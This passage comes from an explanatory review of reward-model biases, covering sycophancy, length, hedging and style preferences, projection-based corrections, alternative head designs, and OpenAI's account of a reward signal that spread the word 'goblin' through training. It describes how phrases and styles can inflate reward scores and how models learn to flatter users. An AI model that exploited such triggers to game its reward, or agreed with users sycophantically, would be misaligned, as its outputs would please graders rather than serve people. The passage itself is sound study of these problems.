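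| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column should be 100% for every model, because each had already ranked these answers correctly. Yet a correct suggestion made Skywork's Llama model choose a different answer in about 11% of cases. A preference for agreement can't explain that, so some of the errors after wrong suggestions may also be a reaction to the added sentence itself. Ai2's model comes closest to plain sycophancy, since it follows correct suggestions almost always and wrong ones more than half the time. Skywork's Llama model follows wrong suggestions about half as often as Ai2's, which again suggests that training affects this behavior.

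### The style of particular language models

A reward model might also favour text that resembles the output of a certain language model. To measure the resemblance, the researchers calculated how probable each response was under ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. For a language model m,

Δₘ(x, y) = sₘ(x, y) − median of s(x, y) over the other nine models

where s is the logarithm of the response's probability divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes much of what makes a response ordinary to every language model, such as common words. A positive Δ means that the response is more typical of m than of the others.

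The researchers then correlated Δ with the reward scores of 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. Most of the correlations are weak, but all five reward models give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork's small Qwen model.

None of the reward models is built on Qwen2.5 7B, and the Skywork models show little preference for the style of their own base models. The correlation with the style of Llama 3.1 8B is 0.19 for Skywork's Llama model and 0.17 for its larger Qwen model. The correlation with the style of Qwen3 8B, the larger Qwen model's own base, is 0.08 for the Llama model and 0.06 for the Qwen model.

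Across the ten styles, the correlations follow a similar pattern in Skywork's two larger models (r = 0.92) but a much less similar one in the two Llama-based models (r = 0.54). Ten values per model are few, but they suggest that these style preferences depend more on shared training than on a shared base model, unlike the preferences for value words in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

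Some of the apparent effect of style on the scores may be an effect of quality. Qwen2.5 7B writes much better than Llama 2 7B, whose style correlates negatively with the scores of all three Skywork models. If good responses tend to look more like the output of better models, a reward model unaffected by style would produce similar figures.

### A lean towards their own lineage

Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had many reward models rank the eight responses to each prompt. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of those built on Llama's chat model and on Tulu, Ai2's family of chat models. The quality of a response can't explain this, because every reward model saw the same text.

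The effect is small but statistically significant, and it holds separately for reward models trained on Tulu's preference data and for those trained on Skywork's. Training on Tulu's data, which includes Tulu's own responses, does strengthen the preference for Tulu. Tulu and Llama's chat model both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1, so pretraining alone can't explain the effect. Some of it must come from the later training that turned them into different chat models.

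A mismatch in lineage between a reward model and the policy it trains may matter a good deal. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from an early version of Tulu that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Three reward models built on Llama's chat model had the best RewardBench 2 scores, between 69 and 73, but raised the policy's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Nine built on Tulu and trained on data that included Tulu's preferences scored between 50 and 69 and raised the average to about 60.

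When the reward models were only used to choose the best of 16 finished responses, those built on Llama did better than the others, so they weren't bad at picking good responses. *One Bias After Another* suggests that sensitivity to style may partly explain the trouble in training, but neither team tested this.

### Subtracting a direction from the hidden state

The correction begins with pairs of examples that differ in one feature, such as a hedged and a plain version of the same answer. The researchers run both through the reward model and record the hidden state h at the last token. They average the hidden states of the hedged examples, subtract the average for the plain ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p, called a difference-of-means probe.

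For any new response, they then remove the part of its hidden state that lies along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The number α sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. The method is known as null-space projection because, at full strength, nothing of h is left along p. If the head is a single row of numbers u, the new score is

u · h_new = u · h − α (p · h)(u · p)

If h = (3, 1), u = (0.5, 2) and p = (0, 1), the original score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. The hidden state has 1 unit along p, and the head's weight along p is 2, so the correction subtracts 1 × 2 = 2 and leaves a score of 1.5.

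If the head is linear, replacing u with u − α (u · p) p gives the same result without changing h. The correction therefore only edits the head, so it takes almost no compute and, unlike a head designed from the start to isolate such features, works on a model that someone else has trained.

The algebra also guarantees that a full-strength correction (α = 1) removes the hedge's average effect on the examples used to find p. Let d be the difference between the two averages, so that p is d divided by its length. The hedge changes the score by u · d on average before the correction and by (1 − α) u · d afterwards, which is zero at α = 1, half the original effect at α = 0.5, and reversed at α = 1.5. Tests on other examples show whether the direction carries over to them and whether removing it also removes useful information.

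### How well the correction works

Hedging responds best. The length correction also works, though less completely.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging, before → after | Verbose minus concise, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
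| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |

Removing the length bias from DeBERTa lowers its accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, because length was the only signal it used. For Skywork's Llama model, the correction closes only about a quarter of the gap.

After the hedging correction, all the models still prefer the plain version of a correct answer when they had ranked that answer above the wrong one. The researchers say that every model prefers the hedged version when it had ranked the wrong answer higher, but on arithmetic, Skywork's larger Qwen model still prefers the plain version in 61% of these cases.

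The hedging direction also seems to capture more than one stock phrase. On RewardBench 2, the correction changed which of two responses a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told which response was newly preferred. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40. The difference is modest, but it is in the expected direction and unlikely to be chance.

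For the confidence labels, the correction at full strength raises the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork's larger Qwen model, but lowers it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork's Llama model and from 0.271 to 0.102 for Ai2's Llama model. At half strength, all three are between 0.33 and 0.35. At α = 1.5, no model has a correlation above 0.06. In the Llama-based models, the preference for "high" evidently contained information about whether the answer was right, which the full correction removed. A developer would have to choose α on separate data, since picking the best value from the test results makes the method look better than it is.

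The correction has mixed results on answer order. When the options are lettered A to D, it reduces the standard deviation of DeBERTa's arithmetic accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork's Llama model, the standard deviation barely changes, from 7.6 points to 7.7.

The correction fails on sycophancy. For Skywork's larger Qwen model on BigBench, it reduces the rate of following wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduces the rate of following correct suggestions, on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For Ai2's model on arithmetic, it raises the rate of following wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

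### The cost to accuracy

The corrections reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly. Removing the position, length, hedging and confidence directions together lowers the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model from 89.4% to 88.9% and leaves that of its larger Qwen model at 85.4%. Skywork's smaller Qwen model loses 1.7 points, and Ai2's model loses 1.9.

The researchers express this as a formal test, which a correction passes if the model loses less than 5 points. That limit is generous, because 5 points also separates the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Every correction passed, but the observed losses are better evidence than the pass results.

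Accuracy also doesn't show how much the scores themselves change. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrinks the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. The researchers interpret such narrowing as the removal of inflated rewards, but it seems unlikely that hedging accounted for three quarters of the gap. The direction probably overlaps with a more general signal of quality, and enough of that signal remains elsewhere in the hidden state to preserve the ranking. If rewards shrink and the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same, a policy in training will also learn less from them.

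The researchers also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. They computed new length directions for each benchmark, so this test doesn't show whether a direction found in arithmetic would help with ordinary chat. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against responses chosen by the uncorrected model was 54.4% for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the Skywork models. The correction made Ai2's model worse, with a win rate of 46.2%.

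On arithmetic, the average accuracy of the chosen responses rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. The newer models had little to correct, because their scores were almost unrelated to length among 64 ordinary attempts at the same problem, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.03. The strong penalty on the 477-word rewrites may rarely affect the solutions that a policy normally writes.

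The choice of measure can also make a weak correction look strong. Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed estimating how scores vary with length across all prompts and subtracting that trend. On AlpacaEval, their method cuts the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts are pooled. But reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation is 0.10 without correction and 0.116 with their method. Projection lowers it to 0.035.

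### Simple and complex biases

The Stanford team calls the length, hedging and position biases simple, because removing a direction reduces them, and the sycophancy and style biases complex, because they are hard to reduce this way. The evidence on style is indirect, since the researchers report no attempt to remove it by projection. They argue that style is too entangled with content for any single direction to work.

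As a further check, they trained a classifier on the hidden states to separate two groups of examples, such as verbose and concise solutions. They then removed the direction the classifier had used from the hidden states and trained another classifier. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

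| Feature | Original hidden states | One direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

A simple feature should be easy to detect at first and almost undetectable after one removal. Hedging fits this well. But style behaves much like position, and length remains more detectable after removal in Skywork's small Qwen model than style does in any model. These figures don't support classing position as a simple bias and style as a complex one.

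The sycophancy row measures something different, because it compares agreement with a user who is wrong to agreement with a user who is right. Even if the classifier can't separate the two groups, they may share a single direction for agreement, as the researchers acknowledge. Removing that direction would remove both good and bad agreement, which is roughly what happened. The confidence labels caused similar trouble in the Llama-based models, although these models also respond to a single direction. Whether the reward model also uses the feature for something legitimate may be a better dividing line than how simply the feature is stored.

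### When one correction creates another bias

A correction that removes one fault can push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama chat model on the scores of Skywork's Llama reward model, with and without a penalty for each token in the response. The strongest penalty reduced the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

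Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. A likely reason is that hedges take up tokens, and this reward model already scores hedged answers lower. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, with four runs per setting. It penalises length directly instead of projecting it out of the hidden state, so it doesn't show whether projection would have the same side effect.

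Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the outcome also depends on the policy, which may produce responses unlike any in the set. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two policies from different lineages and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, including their own projection method, came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias.

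## Reward models built with other heads

Removing a direction corrects a scalar head after training. Other researchers have changed the head, or the training around it, so that a reward model handles length, uncertainty or separate qualities differently from the start. Several of these designs date from 2024 and ranked near the top of RewardBench when Christian and colleagues chose ten models for their token search. Seven of the ten models use one of these designs: RLHFlow's ArmoRM, nicolinho's two QRMs, LxzGordon's URM and Ray2333's three GRMs.

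### Nineteen ratings and a gate

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 ratings of a response, then combines them. Five of the ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) come from HelpSteer, a collection of human judgements. The others include honesty and truthfulness as judged by GPT-4, a safe-or-unsafe label and five qualities of code. Each rating rᵢ has its own row of weights wᵢ, so rᵢ = wᵢ · h.

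Most of the ratings turned out to rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a share of the verbosity rating from each one:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

Each λᵢ is chosen so that rᵢ′ is uncorrelated with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.3. A long response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.9 drops to 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.53. A concise response with a helpfulness score of 0.7 and a verbosity score of 0.4 drops only to 0.58, so it now ranks higher.

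A small network, the gate, then reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights gᵢ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

R = Σ gᵢ rᵢ′

For a dangerous request, the gate can put most of the weight on safety. It never sees the response, so for any one prompt x the terms can be collected into a single row:

R = u(x) · h, where u(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) (wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)

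ArmoRM is therefore a scalar head whose weights change with the prompt. A phrase still changes the score by u(x) · (h′ − h), but the same shift in the hidden state can change the score a lot for one prompt and hardly at all for another. The verbosity correction, however, uses the same λᵢ for every prompt. It removes an average correlation over one dataset, so length may still affect the score for particular kinds of request.

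Wang and colleagues froze a finished Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and trained only the new layers. The two models therefore have identical hidden states and differ only in how they turn them into a score. On RewardBench, the overall score rose from 83.6 to 89.0. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell slightly on easy chat. The hidden states evidently contained information that the original head didn't use. But the new layers also learned from nearly 600,000 rated examples and ten preference datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their design and how much from the extra data. RewardBench accuracy also doesn't show whether padding a response still raises its score.

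*reward-lens* later tested ArmoRM and Skywork's Llama-based model on pairs of responses that differ in one surface feature. The table gives Cohen's d, which is positive when the model gives higher scores to the versions with more of the feature.

| Feature | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
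| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

The value of −0.02 for length is what the verbosity correction was meant to produce, but three pairs are too few to show that the correction worked. The models also differ in training data and Llama version, so the opposite signs for confidence and formatting are weak evidence about the effect of the heads.

The same paper adds directions for concepts such as agreement to the hidden states and measures how the score changes. Adding one unit of agreement raises Skywork's score by 1.002 and ArmoRM's by 0.0034. Most of this 300-fold difference comes from the models' different score scales, because the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs is 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The effects are 16% and 4% of those gaps. The directions probably do not isolate the concepts they are named after, since confidence and hedging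 are near opposites, yet adding either one raises Skywork's score, by 0.766 and 0.711 respectively.

### What ArmoRM's ratings measure

Named ratings help a developer find a bias only if each rating measures the quality it is named after. An informal, self-published analysis from 2026 tested this on ArmoRM, first by computing the correlations between the model's ratings of 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. Of the 171 pairs of ratings, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and helpfulness and correctness were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94.

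Most of the correlation must come from the hidden states, because the rows of weights point in nearly perpendicular directions and the overlap between them explains only 28% of the variance in the correlations. Two perpendicular rows will still produce similar ratings if responses that lie far along one direction also tend to lie far along the other. This problem could affect any design that splits the score into separate outputs, since all the outputs are computed from the same vector.

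The analysis then measured how often each rating was higher for the response that people preferred. It used 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, and pairs from HelpSteer2 whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on the rest.

| Rating | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, pairs chosen for that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
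| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The 95% figure for verbosity, from 200 pairs, matters most because ArmoRM's length correction depends on that rating. The figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs. The low numbers for HH-RLHF are weaker evidence of failure than they look. An accurate verbosity rating need not predict which response people prefer, and when annotators chose the less harmful response, it may often have been the less helpful one.

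HelpSteer2 is a fairly easy test because it rates the same five qualities as a dataset that ArmoRM learned from. A more basic problem is that the analysis reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. It is unclear which outputs those results describe, so they are best set aside, along with the analysis's conclusions about safety. The five ratings in the table do have the names of ArmoRM objectives, and the results for verbosity and complexity suggest that the analysis matched at least those two to the right outputs.

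### Separate outputs for length and uncertainty

*ODIN* (2024) uses two heads, one for quality and one for length:

r_Q = u_Q · h and r_L = u_L · h

The method trains two heads, r_Q and r_L, on ordinary preference pairs, with a loss designed to make r_L capture the influence of length. Developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone. Making a response longer changes r_Q by u_Q · (h′ − h), so the method works to the extent that training makes u_Q perpendicular to the shifts that length causes. The approach suits length because software can count it, but there is no similar count for flattery or hedging.

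In 2024 researchers worried that reward models favoured long responses. The newer models in *One Bias After Another* instead give lower scores to padded answers to arithmetic problems. A length head that is later discarded could in principle absorb a bias in either direction, but a developer who assumed that these models still favoured long responses would correct them in the wrong direction.

QRM, from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), predicts a distribution for each quality instead of a single rating. Quantile regression, an established statistical method, does this by penalising errors unequally. If y is the actual rating and q the estimate for quantile τ, the loss is

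τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

With τ at 0.9, an estimate 0.5 too low has a loss of 0.45, while one 0.5 too high has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore moves the estimate towards a value that about 90% of ratings fall below. Repeating this for several values of τ gives an estimate of the whole distribution, and a gate combines the distributions for the separate qualities. A developer can then penalise responses whose combined distribution has a low lower end. The paper reports that a policy trained in this way produced fewer extremely poor responses.

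*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), or URM, also gives the reward model a head that predicts a distribution. A survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), describes how the variance of that distribution serves as a penalty when training a policy. In its simplest form, such a penalty looks like this:

R = μ(h) − k v(h)

where μ is the mean, v the variance and k a positive constant. A phrase that raises the mean by 2 and the variance by 1 gains 2 − k. This protects against phrases that make the model unsure. It may do little against a phrase that appears almost entirely in preferred responses, because the training pairs agree about that phrase and give the model no reason to be unsure.

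One version of URM started from Skywork's finished Llama-based model and raised its RewardBench score from 92.5 to 92.9. The additional training could easily account for such a small gain. Neither that figure nor QRM's result measures how adding a phrase to a response changes the score the model gives it.

### Keeping the language-model head

Training with a randomly initialized scalar head can damage the hidden states it reads. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the preferred response's hidden state is −g u, where u is the head's weight vector and g is 1 minus the probability of the right choice. The first training steps therefore push the hidden states of preferred responses along u while its direction is still random. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier theoretical work showing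 that a random head can distort what a network has learned and make it less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

Their design, GRM, keeps the base model's unembedding matrix next to the scalar head during training. Both read the same hidden states, and the loss is

L = (1 − α) L_BT + α L_text

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and L_text keeps the hidden states usable for generating text. In the version that worked most reliably,

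L_text = −ln σ( β ln π(y⁺|x) )

which falls as the preferred response becomes more probable. Only the scalar head produces the score, so the path from hidden state to score is the usual one. What differs is the hidden states that training leaves behind.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same pairs from Unified Feedback, which makes their comparison better controlled than one between published models. They tested accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection and on two other datasets.

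| Training | Pairs | Unified Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base model | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM helps most on the unfamiliar datasets, especially HHH-Alignment, as the theory predicts. The frozen model does worst everywhere, so the hidden states need to change, at least with this base model.

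Protecting the base model's hidden states might also preserve its biases. This could explain why *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found a wide gap on agency and communion words between Ray2333's Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs. Those models were trained on a mixture of about 632,000 pairs with the GRM loss, and then on Skywork's pairs with the standard loss. With the standard loss alone, by contrast, 106,000 pairs were enough to shrink the gap considerably.

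The researchers say confirming this would take more targeted experiments. The idea is plausible, since a language model's probabilities for "Freedom" and "Love" come from the hidden states that L_text protects. However, L_text also trains both models to produce the same preferred responses, which should make their word choices more similar. The GRMs also learned from a different mixture of data. The missing experiment would train Gemma and Llama twice on the same 632,000 pairs, once with α set to zero and once with α set to GRM's value.

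### A score made of readable features

SARM, from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, puts a sparse autoencoder between the hidden state and the score. The autoencoder's encoder turns the hidden state at the last token into a much longer list of features and sets all but the strongest to zero:

z = TopK( W (h − b) ) and r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

With Llama 3 8B, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text. They then attached its encoder to the middle layer of the language model, discarded the layers above, and froze the encoder. They then trained the remaining layers and the weights wᵢ on Skywork's preference pairs.

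A phrase changes the score by Σ wᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ), so a developer could list the features the phrase switches on or off and adjust their weights. Changing a weight has no effect on responses in which that feature is inactive. In a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. It can still be hard to trace a phrase's effect to particular features, because a newly active feature may push an unrelated one out of the top 192.

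The features are also harder to interpret than their labels suggest. GPT-4o wrote each label from examples of text that activate the feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", yet one of its three published examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", a stock closing line with no ethical content. If the feature responds to this line, adding it could raise a response's score, and a developer who trusted the label would not suspect this. Comparing the scores of a few hundred responses with and without the line would show whether adding it raises the score.

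Zhang and colleagues report these scores on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 66.5 |
| GRM | Llama 3 8B | 67.7 |
| QRM, second version | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 |
| Skywork, scalar head | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 |
| SARM | lower half of Llama 3 8B | 73.6 |

None of the 2024 designs outscores Skywork's scalar head here, though the models also differ in training data. SARM and the Skywork model were trained on the same preference dataset, and SARM leads by only 1.8 points. More data has made a much larger difference. Skywork's second-generation Llama model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 89.4% in the Stanford team's tests, though the scoring may not be exactly the same.

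An ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence about the head itself. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. Most of the drop came from two of the six categories, while mathematics improved slightly. Features learned from ordinary text therefore make this reward model more accurate, but these scores don't measure whether they make it less sensitive to triggers.

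### Which hidden states the head reads

Nearly all of these designs take the hidden state at the last token, but a head could also read the average over all T tokens:

r = u · (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

This is the same as scoring every position and averaging the scores. A three-token phrase in a 100-token response then supplies 3% of the average directly and influences the positions after it. With last-token scoring, the phrase has only the indirect influence. Averaging might limit the effect of a phrase at the very end of a response, where few positions follow it, but that depends on what the network learns during training.

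Averaging did not change the pattern that Razin and colleagues found, but they measured only accuracy. To learn whether averaging affects sensitivity to trigger phrases, someone would need to train two models that differ only in this respect and add the same phrases at the start, middle and end of a response.

The layer that the head reads from also matters. *reward-lens* applied the final head to the hidden states at every layer. In Skywork's model, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of pair. *reward-lens* attributes the earlier rise to ArmoRM's multiple ratings, but its default direction for ArmoRM is a plain average of the 19 rows, which leaves out the gate. Earlier layers may still contain the information when the gap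 rises late. SARM reads from the middle layer and scores well, because training adapts the layers below to the new head.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects an already trained reward model by editing only the weights of its linear scalar head. The hidden states do not change, and the model needs no retraining.

The method does need data to find the edits. Liu and colleagues train a sparse encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses in Skywork's pairs. They tie some of its features to named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For length, word counts show the encoder what to track, and responses rewritten to be longer or shorter tell it which direction means "longer". For each attribute a, they compute C, the direction in which hidden states vary along with that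 feature, and edit the head:

u_a = u − λ [ (u · C) / (C · C) ] C

This is the Stanford team's projection with a different direction, and λ sets its strength. The method adds a way to choose the edits. For each attribute, it uses the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it then picks the attributes that most influence the scores there, without using data on which responses people preferred.

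The table shows accuracy before and after combining several edits. Arena-StyleConflict consists of human votes in which style and preference point in different directions.

| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0 → 66.9 | 22.9 → 39.7 | 73.9 → 75.6 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9 → 54.1 | 36.2 → 43.6 | 70.1 → 78.9 |
| GRM Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9 → 63.9 | 34.1 → 45.2 | 70.1 → 74.7 |
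| Mistral 7B | 44.6 → 55.4 | 20.3 → 56.1 | 63.2 → 76.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3 → 63.9 | 50.7 → 69.6 | 57.8 → 63.7 |

The edits improve every figure, with average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fine-tuning with RRM gained only 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, although it did better than the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Before editing, both GRMs picked the response that people preferred in only about a third of the style conflicts, so protecting the hidden states had not stopped them from relying on style. Three of the five models still score below chance on those conflicts after the edits. A model that had learned to penalize polished text would also do well on the style conflicts, and the main safeguard against such overcorrection is the limit on lost accuracy.

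The improvement depended heavily on the direction of the edit. When Liu and colleagues edited the head along the direction that the autoencoder uses to represent an attribute, a single edit raised the score on each benchmark by about half a point. With C, a single edit raised the scores by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

They also trained two policies, one from Qwen and one from Llama, on the Mistral-based model's scores. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses.

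| Policy | Scores used in training | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | none | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited scores, the Qwen policy's responses grew by 11 words instead of 57, and the Llama policy's became slightly shorter than before training. Quality was higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama. The experiment uses two policies from different lineages, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. However, it doesn't measure stated confidence, which rose when they tested a length penalty.

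## "Goblin" and apologies: words that reward signals favoured during training

Most tests of triggers measure how a finished reward model scores a given text. In two cases published in 2026, a language model had started to overuse certain words, and researchers traced the overuse back to the reward used in its training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the better documented of the two cases. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed. Without the absolute rates, these figures show only a relative increase, perhaps from a very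 low base.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be a playful mentor, undercut pretension through playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

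The concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible. Instructions like these would probably produce some goblins in any model, and people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the instructions explain part of the pattern. It also suspected training because the word seemed to become more common with successive models.

### An audit of the reward signals

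During reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs for each task, and OpenAI scores them with more than one reward signal. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. OpenAI gives no formula, but for each signal the comparison amounts to

uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one

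The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, compared with the roughly half expected if the words had no connection with the score. The number of datasets isn't public, but 21 is the smallest that gives this percentage, with 16 positive. Even with 21, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 75 tries, or somewhat more often if the signal was singled out as the most striking of several. The percentage counts only the direction of the uplift, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

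The audit compares outputs for the same task but doesn't match their wording. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so a reward for playfulness should score it higher even if the word itself has no effect. Scoring the same answer with and without the word, as in a paired test of a trigger, would show whether the word itself raises the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

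This gap matters less for training than for diagnosis, because training reinforces whole outputs. Suppose a model writes four answers to one task, and only the first contains "goblin". The reward model scores them 2.4, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0. A common training method subtracts from each score the average of the other three, which gives +0.4 for the first answer and about −0.13 for each of the others. The update then favours every token in the first answer, including "goblin", even if the higher score came from the jokes around it. If "goblin" keeps appearing in the more playful answers, it becomes more common whether or not it is a trigger in the strict sense.

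Each score may have been reasonable on its own. As OpenAI says, a "little goblin" in one answer could be harmless or even charming. The problem is the repetition of the metaphor across many answers, which a reward that scores one response at a time can't detect.

### How the word spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, mentions might have risen from 1% to 3% of outputs with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.03% without them.

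A language model uses the same weights in both conditions, so we should expect some transfer. The equal proportions also suggest a simple mechanism, in which training may add a fixed amount to a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. This would multiply the word's odds by the same factor in every context. OpenAI doesn't propose a mechanism at this level, and other changes to the network could produce a similar pattern.

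Reusing the model's outputs can spread the word further. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

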